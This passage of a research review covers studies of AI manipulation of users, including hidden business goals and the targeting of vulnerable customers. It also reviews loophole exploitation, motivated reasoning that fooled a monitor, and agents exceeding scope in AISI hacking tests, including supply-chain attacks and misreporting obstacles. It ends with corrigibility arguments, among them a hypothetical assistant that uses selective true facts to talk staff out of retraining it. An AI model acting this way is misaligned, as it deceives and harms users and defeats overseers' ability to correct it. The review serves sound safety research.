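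The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

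The simulated users limit what these results can show. Williams and colleagues argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, since a small minority was enough to produce the effect. That is a fair defence of the therapy result, but they concede that their advice setting is unrealistic. They didn't use real people because repeatedly deploying such models would have been costly and could have raised ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and others in which training on feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators about whether answers were correct.

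The users also had no lasting values for the chatbot to change. Each conversation contained one or two exchanges, and in the therapy setting the chatbot exploited the user's existing wish to do something harmful. The advice setting comes closer to a case of changing people, because those users were undecided and the chatbot's messages affected what they did. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce clearly more harm. So the experiments didn't properly test the prediction that longer periods make changing people more worthwhile.

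### Measuring manipulation in 2026

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later tested a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 real people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

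Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and it had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques on half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Everyone then rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

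In the policy experiments, the model changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, whether or not it had instructions to use manipulative techniques. A language model that judged the policy conversations found at least one of eight such techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies with the instructions and 8.8% without them. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much they influenced people.

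Results on the other topics were different. On investments, the model with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's beliefs than the model without them. On supplements, people who talked to the model without those instructions were less likely to strengthen their original belief than people who read the cards. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore can't assume a reassuring result on one topic or in one country will hold elsewhere.

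Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied chat assistants that businesses put on their websites. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they first recorded which of two options a model recommended without instructions to favour either. They then told it to get the customer to take the other. In one example, an airline customer short of money asks whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommends the refund every time until its instructions favour the voucher. It then recommends the voucher and gives the customer's lack of money as the reason.

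Across 619,600 replies from 15 models, 14 of the models followed the business's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal option in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine openly available models, the share of replies that pushed the option rose from 13.9% with no instruction to 54.1% with a plain instruction, and to 69.3% when the instruction offered points for success.

To test whether the models targeted vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The targeting effect is how much more the instruction increased the rate of exploitative replies to the original message than to its opposite. Across the nine open models, the effect was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. It was −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so in that case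 the models targeted customers who said the opposite.

An outside auditor usually sees the conversation but not the instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, while language models asked to judge without that training averaged at most 62%. But half the replies in each test set were exploitative, and an auditor would probably face a much smaller share. If 5% of replies were exploitative, and the detector was wrong equally often about exploitative and other replies, only about 17% of the replies it flagged would be exploitative. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training.

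No real customers took part in this study, so it measures only what models do. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others that measured how people respond. When participants took advice from GPT-4o with a hidden objective, their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, though they still rated the adviser as helpful.

### Ability, tendency and incentive

The 2026 studies measure two properties. Ability is how far a system can move people when it tries to manipulate them, and tendency is how often it uses manipulative means under given conditions. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's tendency didn't consistently predict its success, so counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people. Likewise, GPT-6.1-sol's low rate of pushing is evidence about its tendency under five sets of instructions, but not much evidence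 about how persuasive it could be.

Neither study tested for a third property, an incentive to alter people's values. The experimenters gave each model a goal and examined how it pursued that goal, but the set-up gave no model an advantage if people's values changed to suit it. Williams and colleagues used approval as the training reward, which created an incentive to win approval from users with the values they already had.

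A system can have this incentive without showing any sign of the other two. A video site scored on clicks over a year gains if its viewers come to prefer whatever it can supply most cheaply. It could change their preferences just by ordering its recommendations, without making false statements or appealing to fear. An assessor can check the design for this incentive by asking which version of the person supplies the score, over what period, and whether the system's actions can affect that version. The video site's score comes from the viewer at each moment for a year, which is the rule under which the system converts Bob.

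To test whether the incentive has had an effect, the shopping company could extend the comparison of two groups with different scores by adding a third group that shops without the assistant. Several months later, when any temporary enthusiasm has faded, someone outside the company would ask all the customers what they value. The company would choose and publish the questions and the baseline before the trial began, so that it couldn't later pick ones that made the assistant look harmless.

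Because an average can hide a large effect on a few people, the company could also recruit extra customers who depend heavily on the assistant or are short of money, and report their results separately.

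## Looking for self-serving interpretation in trained language models

A shopping assistant that decides Nora values snacking might be serving itself, or it might just be wrong about her. An experimenter can't tell which from one basket of crisps, and so has to compare many choices. The evidence must allow two readings, one of which suits the model's goal or training. The model must then pick that reading more often than it does when neither reading suits its goal or training better.

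It is easy to neglect the comparison with cases where the model has nothing to gain. Suppose a model picks the reading that benefits it 70% of the time. If it picks the same reading 70% of the time when it has nothing to gain, it has a habit of interpretation, perhaps a bad one, but shows no sign of a self-serving motive. If it picks that reading only 40% of the time when it has nothing to gain, the stake accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points.

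### Loopholes in requests and rules

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), followed by an ambiguous request or rule that conflicted with it. In their simplest test, the model controls a robot holding several objects. It must keep as many as possible but hand them over on request. A user asks for "some of your gold rings". Handing over one ring arguably complies, although people who ask for some rings nearly always want more than one.

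Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away one even when it had 10,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave away more than one. The price of the object made no clear difference, although Choi and colleagues had expected models to be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars.

The models that gave one object understood the user. When Choi and colleagues left out the goal and asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one, all the larger models answered "more than one" every time. This is close to a control condition, but it changes the question as well as removing the goal. A better control would have been to ask a model with no goal how many objects it would give.

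A second test had a stronger control. It used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". The model had to use such a rule to work out either its points in a card game or a client's tax rate. Choi and colleagues presented each rule twice, swapping the two payoffs the second time. On their scale, 0 means always choosing the lower number and 100 means always choosing the higher one, so a model that kept to one reading would average 50.

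| Model | Response to "some" | Card game (above 50 favours the model) | Tax (below 50 favours the client) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | More than one | 69.8 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | One | 59.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o | More than one | 55.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | More than one | 54.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Usually one | 51.4 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | More than one | 49.7 | 49.4 |

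Claude's 69.8 is the average it would get if it switched readings to suit the payoffs in 40% of pairs and kept to one reading in the rest. The wording of the rule and the facts stayed the same within each pair, so a fixed misunderstanding of "and" and "or" can't explain the switching. When the facts left only the less profitable answer, Claude followed the card game's rules 93% of the time and GPT-4o did so more than 99% of the time, so the models weren't just writing down the higher number.

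The tax results are harder to interpret, because many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay the lower rate. Some reasoned that high taxes can reduce revenue. Qwen-2.5-72B, which had the lowest tax score, predicted less than 4% of the time that the government would want the higher rate. Its low score may therefore reflect an attempt to do what it predicted the government wanted.

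Choi and colleagues print one of Claude's explanations from the card game. Claude had drawn a heart-shaped card with a black background and the letter H. The rule gave 10 points for a card that "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. Claude first decided that the H earned it 10 points. It then noted that the question asked for the maximum, wrote out both ways of bracketing the rule, and claimed 90 points under the second. Choi and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its behaviour, but here the payoffs test supports the same conclusion.

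It is less clear that Claude was serving itself. The prompt required Claude to obtain the maximum points, which Claude could reasonably take as an instruction about how to read the rule. Giving away one ring likewise satisfies both of the robot's instructions literally. These models may have been serving whoever wrote the system prompt, as a lawyer serves her client by finding a favourable reading of a contract.

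The third test used 36 short stories that psychologists had written to study how people use loopholes. In one, a worker asked to put "some paper" in the printer can fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. People behave differently depending on whether a boss, a colleague or a subordinate is asking, but the models showed no consistent difference.

The wording of the choices mattered more. Several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on a larger model's reasoning) mostly gave away more than one object in the first test, but chose the loophole in some of the stories, where it was one of three listed options. Models may therefore exploit a loophole more often when a test lists it than when they have to think of it themselves.

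### Trained habits and opposing instructions

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) introduced the competing goal through training instead of the prompt. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, in five settings. One rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Two rewarded it for choosing between a safe option and a gamble, with the safe option rewarded in one setting and the gamble in the other. The last two did the same for a choice between an immediate reward and a larger delayed one.

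Training lasted ten rounds. In each round the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. They then tested it on new prompts with a constitution that called for the opposite of what training had rewarded. The model had to reason through the constitution's principles before answering.

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), where motivated reasoning means working towards a conclusion chosen in advance. Over the ten rounds, motivated reasoning rose steadily in all five settings, while the models followed their constitutions less often. To check the ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from a single setting. The researcher's score matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and was within one point of it in 46.

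In one example, the constitution asked for the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model recommended the immediate reward, stretched a principle about helpfulness to support it, and dismissed the later reward with the remark "I may not even need it in a year". In another, a model argued that writing a racist essay would help society because it would anger people into combating racism.

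These experiments have a useful baseline because they tested the same model on the same constitution before and after training. A model trained to prefer safe options found reasons for caution in a constitution that favored risk-taking, and a model trained to prefer gambles found reasons for risk in one that favored caution, so the wording of either constitution can't explain both results.

The results leave open whether the model's interpretation produced its answer, or whether training had already fixed the answer and the model then composed an interpretation to fit. The main version of the test encouraged fitting the interpretation to the answer because, except in the setting with harmful requests, it had the model say what it thought the right response was before working through the principles. The models complied more when Howe and Carroll told them simply to follow the constitution,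 but in most settings compliance still fell as training went on.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model. They doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on examples that conflict with its later instructions, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples did. Their result still matters for oversight because adding the reasoning led a small monitoring model to approve some answers that it had rejected when given only the answer.

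Asking the model itself may not help much either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that look for loopholes in institutional rules. Four openly available models found strategies matching 46 to 52% of a set of historical fixes to such rules. Asked to criticise the loopholes it had found, the trained model flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

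### Stakes that have no effect, and ambiguities that models miss

Cues that motivate people don't necessarily motivate language models. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. In one of the original studies, participants read about an American energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their choice of party moved towards their party's position.

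Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and cues as the human participants, without assigning them a personality or a political party. They measured how closely each model's average answers tracked the participants' average answers across the different versions of a study. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. GPT-4o mini had both the lowest and the highest, in different studies. In one study, some models were also given demographic details, but this didn't produce the human pattern.

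This doesn't contradict the loophole experiments, because a model with no party gains nothing by agreeing with one. But it means an assessor can't assume a model has the same stakes as a person. The evidence is also limited, since only three of the ten models answered often enough for Pate and colleagues to compare them with people in all four studies. And a low correlation rules out only a human-like pattern, so a model could still respond to the same cues in some other way.

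*Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (2026) tested stakes more directly, in about 10,000 trials with seven models. The models could complete their task by exploiting a planted security flaw, but the prompt contained a rule against doing so. Offering an incentive produced no detectable exploitation, which, with 50 trials per condition, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. But when the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 that it was solving a puzzle that might contain hidden clues, it exploited the flaw in 38 to 40% of trials, despite the rule. It had nothing extra to gain, and the new description seems to have changed how it understood the task.

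Models also act on ambiguous instructions without any apparent motive. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change to the instruction, the tools or the situation. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

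The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. For pairs where the change made the requested action ambiguous, scores ranged from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5. In one task outside that group, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

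In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, agents had already seen that reason in 74% of the cases where they failed to stop. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the document's contents. The agents may not have understood what such a label required, or they may have put finishing the task ahead of it. The scores don't distinguish these explanations, because in every pair the mistaken choice was also the one that completed the task.

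The examiner may also be wrong about whether a model misread its instructions. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 50 tasks in which an agent handles airline bookings under a written policy, and found loopholes affecting seven of them. In some cases, an agent could make a change it would otherwise have to refuse by first upgrading the booking. Some agents did this and others declined, and both choices are defensible according to the paper.

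Average success was 37% on the seven tasks with loopholes and 51% on the others. GPT-5, the strongest model on the ordinary tasks, did 32 percentage points worse on the seven, while the other two models did about 5 points worse. If those seven tasks were just harder, we would expect the strongest model's success rate to drop least. A test for self-serving interpretation therefore needs agreement on which readings are acceptable, or it may count a reasonable reading as misconduct.

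### Permission read too broadly

Some overreach seems to happen because models assume that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), coding agents had to fix bugs that the software's developers had already fixed in later code. With an ordinary prompt and internet access, the agents tried to exploit that later code in up to 74.6% of cases. When the prompt stated principles for how to work, the agents mostly followed them, and attempts of all kinds fell to single-digit percentages.

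In a more serious case in July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing their hacking skills. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report quoted by the software developer Willison, AISI found 19 such actions across 122 attempts, and some of the actions were aimed at real people.

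The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had given the agents internet access and hadn't explicitly told them what was prohibited. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, AISI explained that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored routes that the operators had not intended. It is also unclear how far the model recognised that the people were real.

Clearer instructions did not fully solve the problem in AISI's later simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes attacks in which the model tried to slip malicious code into software outside the scope of the test. Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests, never did. After AISI changed the instructions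 to restrict the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This resembles self-serving interpretation, because "use your best judgement" could mean "go ahead" or "decide within the rules you have", and the first reading lets the model continue. But AISI's published figures don't show how Astra reads the same reply when approval would bring it no closer to its goal.

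Astra also sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives two of its justifications, that the action was harmless and that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The first is a reason to override the rule without reinterpreting it. The second is an interpretation, since it treats a list of permitted targets as leaving everything else open. An assessor who counts both as misreadings will overestimate what better wording could achieve.

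OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking of its models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations, but neither figure is a general rate of overreach. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks, and it warned that Astra might behave differently if it detected signs of a simulation.

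In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, it had also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

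Jain's other remarks suggest an explanation that does not require self-serving interpretation. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was difficult to balance this against staying within scope. Training a model to push through obstacles could make it work around a missing permission as it would any other obstacle, even without interpreting what the permission means. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

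OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

### Telling a motive from an error

None of these models chose between theories of human values to serve a goal of its own. Choi and colleagues wrote the goal into the prompt, Howe and Carroll trained a habit into their model, and AISI set Astra's task. In the earlier experiments on user feedback, researchers rewarded the model for winning users' approval. The models misread requests, rules and permissions, whereas Nora's assistant has to decide which parts of her behaviour reflect her values.

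The experiments show that some models can recognise what a person means and still act on a more convenient reading. It would be unwise to build an assistant whose safety depends on its lacking that ability. A further experiment could test whether a model would do the same with evidence about someone's values.

The experimenters would train one copy of a model to get as many crisps as possible into customers' baskets, using only customers whose wishes are clear, and leave a second copy without this training. Both copies would then read Nora's record of evening snacks and morning regrets, along with many similar records, and decide under three conditions whether each customer values snacking (A) or health (B). In the first condition, nothing depends on the decision. In the second, customers classed as A receive crisps. In the third, customers classed as B receive a free packet and those classed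 as A receive none.

Suppose the second copy chooses A 60% of the time in every condition. The table gives invented figures for how often the trained copy might choose A.

| What the trained copy is doing | Nothing at stake | A brings crisps | B brings crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never considering B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reading the records as the other copy does | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Choosing A out of habit | 80% | 80% | 80% |
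| Choosing A out of habit when the prompt mentions crisps | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Choosing whichever reading brings crisps | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The reversed condition matters most because, without it, a habit triggered by the word "crisps" would look the same as a motive. With 300 records in each condition, the margin of error on a gap between 60% and 80% would be about 7 percentage points, so the experiment would not need to be very large.

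The arrangements must reveal nothing about the customers. If the free packet suggested that the shop knew Nora liked crisps, a copy might reasonably change its reading. The experimenters should also include some records with only one reasonable reading, such as a customer who has asked the shop never to send crisps again. A copy that still chooses A there is ignoring the evidence, which is a different fault from interpreting it conveniently. In separate runs, each copy could list every reading that fits a record, to test whether it can detect the ambiguity.

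The same approach would work for permissions. Testers could give Astra the reply about using its best judgement before an out-of-scope action that would help it finish its task, and before one that would not. They could also ask a fresh copy whether the reply gave some other agent permission to act. If Astra treated the reply as approval only when doing so helped its own task, the case for motivated interpretation would be much stronger.

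A goal that nobody deliberately gave the model would be harder to detect, because the experimenters wouldn't know which consequence to vary. They could try many consequences, such as more computing time, less supervision or an easier task, and see which ones shift the model's readings. Some shifts will appear by chance among so many, so they would have to repeat any positive result on new records. A model that recognises the experiment could also hide the effect by reading every record fairly. As thezvi reports, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

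## Judging whether trained corrigibility survives reflection

An AI might accept correction because it is unsure what people want and treats an order to stop as information about that. This kind of deference weakens as the AI becomes more confident that it knows what they want. Training might instead have given it a lasting disposition to accept correction, whatever it believes people want. That disposition depends on what the AI takes words such as "correction" to mean, which it may revise as it learns.

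### Deferring because of uncertainty

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who never errs will approve the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that maximises expected value never loses by deferring to such a person, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

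Real people make mistakes. If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, then in this example acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the person errs less often than the robot expects its own proposal to be wrong. At p = 0.99 and e = 5%, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so the robot acts without asking.

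*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to Alice has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. Rob does better to book without asking if the answer he gets misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2% of the time, which could happen because he mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

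Rob still loses nothing by listening to Alice before he decides. But if he defers to her, he also gives up the option of ignoring her, and at an error rate of 2% he would book the hotel whatever she said. Some agents may rationally choose not to listen, even when the information is free, because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes or aren't certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent has reason to doubt that it will update exactly.

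Neth grants that if Rob's prior is sensible, overruling a doubtful "no" and booking anyway may still be reasonable. But the game was supposed to make people safe without anyone having to get the prior right.

Ryan Carey had already shown in 2018 that mistakes in the designer's model of what people might value can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Observing people may not correct these mistakes. Suppose Nora tells her shopping assistant every morning to stop buying crisps. The order is a mistake made out of guilt if she values snacking (A), and correct if she values her health (B). She gives the same order either way, so an assistant that starts out 90% sure of A stays 90% sure. If ignoring her is worth +10 under A and −10 under B, and obeying is worth 0, then ignoring her is worth 8 on average, so the assistant keeps buying crisps.

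The assistant therefore can't measure the error rate e by watching her. Her orders are always wrong under A and never wrong under B, and everything she does is consistent with her order to stop being a mistake.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a further problem about what happens once the AI has learned all it can. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that gives equal weight to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out the first theory and leaves the other two.

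Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so that guessing, or making half of each, is worth 0.5. If people would achieve 0.6 by the AI's own standard once it was off, letting them switch it off is better than either. But refusing, finding out which product they want, and then making it is worth nearly 1, so an AI that expects to learn more has a reason to stay on until it has.

Designers might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn any more, but this also removes its reason to defer. The AI was willing to leave the outcome to people because their behaviour tracks the right goal, and if their behaviour tracks the goal, the AI can learn the goal from it.

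Ivan Vendrov replied that the argument mixes two separate cases. If the true human goal is among the candidates and the AI's beliefs are accurate, an AI that has finished learning serves people better than they could serve themselves, so shutting it down would be a loss by their own standard. If the true goal isn't among the candidates, the problem is the prior and has little to do with deference.

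This reply works only if the prior includes the true goal and the evidence favours that goal over its rivals. Nora's assistant gives positive probability to both A and B and can finish learning while still 90% sure of the wrong one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar point in a comment on Vendrov's argument. He said that uncertainty about goals doesn't remove the need for a learning method that reaches the right answer given unlimited data, and that many researchers wanted corrigibility precisely so that they could do without such a method. He added that one could still be optimistic if the limit of unlimited data is far away.

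Stuart Russell, whose group developed assistance games, objected that having a machine search for human values is real progress, much as writing an algorithm for square roots improves on guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought this progress didn't help make an AI accept shutdown. He argued that people would need to stop an AI only if its rule for learning values were imperfect, and that an AI with an imperfect rule would resist being stopped.

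Deference that comes from uncertainty is useful early on, while the AI recognizes how little it knows. It protects people least when the AI is confident and wrong, which is when they most need the off switch to work.

### The argument from open concepts

Designers could instead train an AI to accept correction however confident it is. The worry about this approach is that training shows the AI examples of corrigible behaviour, and examples don't fix the full extension of a word, meaning the set of cases it covers. The argument has four steps:

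1. The training cases fit several extensions of "principal", "correction" and "manipulation".
2. Reflection, or a new picture of the world, forces the AI to choose between them.
3. Something favours a less restrictive extension.
4. The AI can still describe itself as corrigible under that extension, so its wish to keep its goals doesn't stop the change.

Suppose the shopping company trains its assistant to accept correction from staff and never to manipulate them. In every training example of manipulation, somebody lies or applies pressure. These examples fit both a narrow definition of manipulation, which covers only lies and pressure, and a wider one, which also covers true statements chosen to get the decision the speaker prefers.

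The assistant later studies why customers change their minds. It finds that everything it writes affects people's decisions, including the order of its facts. The wide reading now seems to forbid any report, so the assistant has to decide where manipulation begins.

Training has also taught it to complete as many orders as it can, and the staff are considering a retraining that would reduce orders. Under the narrow reading, it may write them a report using true facts chosen to make the retraining look unwise. It would have refused a suggestion to start manipulating staff, but it thinks it has worked out what manipulation is, and by that standard its report is advice. The staff read the report, find nothing false in it and cancel the retraining. Nobody gave the system an instruction, so the log shows no disobedience.

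A running system can almost always influence the people who can correct it, so a lot depends on what it counts as manipulation.

### Whether the training cases leave room

Some direct evidence supports the first step, since the models that He and colleagues tested often disagreed about how to apply a rule on preferring human control.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, try to convey corrigibility through short stories, each labelled as showing corrigible behaviour or not. In one labelled corrigible, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. Its principal might want it open, but spoiled food can't be recovered and the door can easily be reopened, so the agent closes it and says that it did. In another, the principal orders all the food in the pantry thrown away, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. This doesn't count as corrigible, because the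 agent is serving some other aim.

Suppose staff are apparently about to delete by accident records they would later need in order to correct the assistant. The refrigerator story suggests that the assistant is allowed to block the deletion and tell them. But an agent that is allowed to block its principal whenever it foresees an irreversible mistake could use the same reasoning to block its own retraining. Adding more stories would settle this case, but other cases would remain unresolved.

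The word "principal" is also open to interpretation. Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* describes the valet of an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. The billionaire can't look through them all, so the valet can sway him by choosing which to put on top. The billionaire is also becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, which he remembers inaccurately, so a fair selection of albums is no longer clearly the right answer. The principal the valet keeps in control could be the billionaire as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he now remembers having been.

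Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility requires someone to settle what the person values. Forbidding a list of bad methods isn't enough, because an AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation could get the same result without them. Someone would have to judge the AI's influence by its outcome, which requires knowing what outcome the person ought to reach. An AI that knew this might as well pursue that outcome directly.

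The conclusion is convincing for an AI with that much persuasive power. With a weaker AI, banning lies and threats prevents a good deal of harm, and Armstrong thinks moderate corrigibility could help people while they work on the larger problem. Some orders also need very little interpretation. "Halt when any of these six people sends this signal" leaves less open than "respect your principal's wishes". But the halt order wouldn't have helped in the example, because the staff never sent the signal.

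A more hopeful reply is that language models already share our concepts. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, notes that models learn what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" from human writing, before developers train them to behave in any particular way. This makes bizarre extensions of those concepts less likely, but it helps less where people disagree, as they do about selective advice. The word "corrigible" may even bring unwanted associations. Potham and Harms replace it with an invented synonym, "anapartistic", because they found that language models connect the usual term with ethical reasoning and balancing the interests of many parties.

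### Whether a better picture of people forces a choice

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that our idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of people. Every decision has earlier causes, but we treat a decision as someone's own if it begins with their free will, and as manipulated if its causes lead back to somebody else's. The better a system can predict how a sentence will change what someone wants, the harder it will be for the system to tell which wants are really that person's.

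Byrnes looked for a definition that would survive this and didn't find one. An AI could compare what people want with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but telling them a plain fact can also change what they want. It could provide information without caring what they conclude, but nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. In ordinary speech, whether we call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" often depends only on whether we approve of it.

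The distinction may still be less confused than he suggests. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, a definition that doesn't require choices to be uncaused. A doctor who explains a risk and a doctor who hides it both affect the patient's decision, but only the second gets around the patient's reasoning. The definition handles clear cases like this one, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant's report is manipulative, because true facts chosen for their effect still influence readers through their reasoning.

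John Wentworth suggested, in reply to a draft, that a precise concept may exist after all. He argued that a general intelligence solves a large problem by handing parts of it to sub-processes. If these could overwrite one another's goals whenever that helped with their own part, the whole system would fail, so any system that works must contain some rule against interference. Byrnes doubted that human brains have such separate parts, and thought that people stay on course by keeping the wider goal in mind. Wentworth acknowledged that we can't tell from his argument what the rule is. Even if we could, the rule might not apply to people, because it protects a sub-process that has a definite task, and Nora is still working out what she wants.

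The evidence from humans is mixed. Most people never resolve the problem of free will but still give honest advice. However, Byrnes observes that people who become skilled at changing others' desires mostly use the skill, and think of it as inspiration or leadership.

He is writing about a hypothetical AI with motivations modelled loosely on the human brain, and says explicitly that he offers no view on language models. No experiment seems to have tested whether a model's concept of manipulation loosens as its understanding of people improves, so for now the second step is supported only by argument.

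### What could favour the looser reading

Unless something favours the looser reading, reflection might just as well make the assistant stricter. In experiments, some models leaned towards the interpretation that served a goal in the prompt or a habit from training, but none of those experiments concerned a model's own corrigibility. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove or outweigh such a goal.

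Potham and Harms would give the AI a single goal, to empower its principal to understand, guide and correct it. It would do other work only because the principal asked. Such an assistant wouldn't care how many orders it completed, so it would have no reason to discourage the retraining. The drawback is that its decency comes entirely from its principal. In their stories, an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust counts as a failure. They rely on oversight of principals and separate technical limits to prevent such uses.

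A single goal can still favour one interpretation of it over another. If the AI does better the more power its principal has over it, it does better with a principal who is easy to empower or a measure of power that is easy to raise. Developers would also have to instil only this goal, even though ordinary training rewards finishing tasks. The proposal is a research agenda and reports no results.

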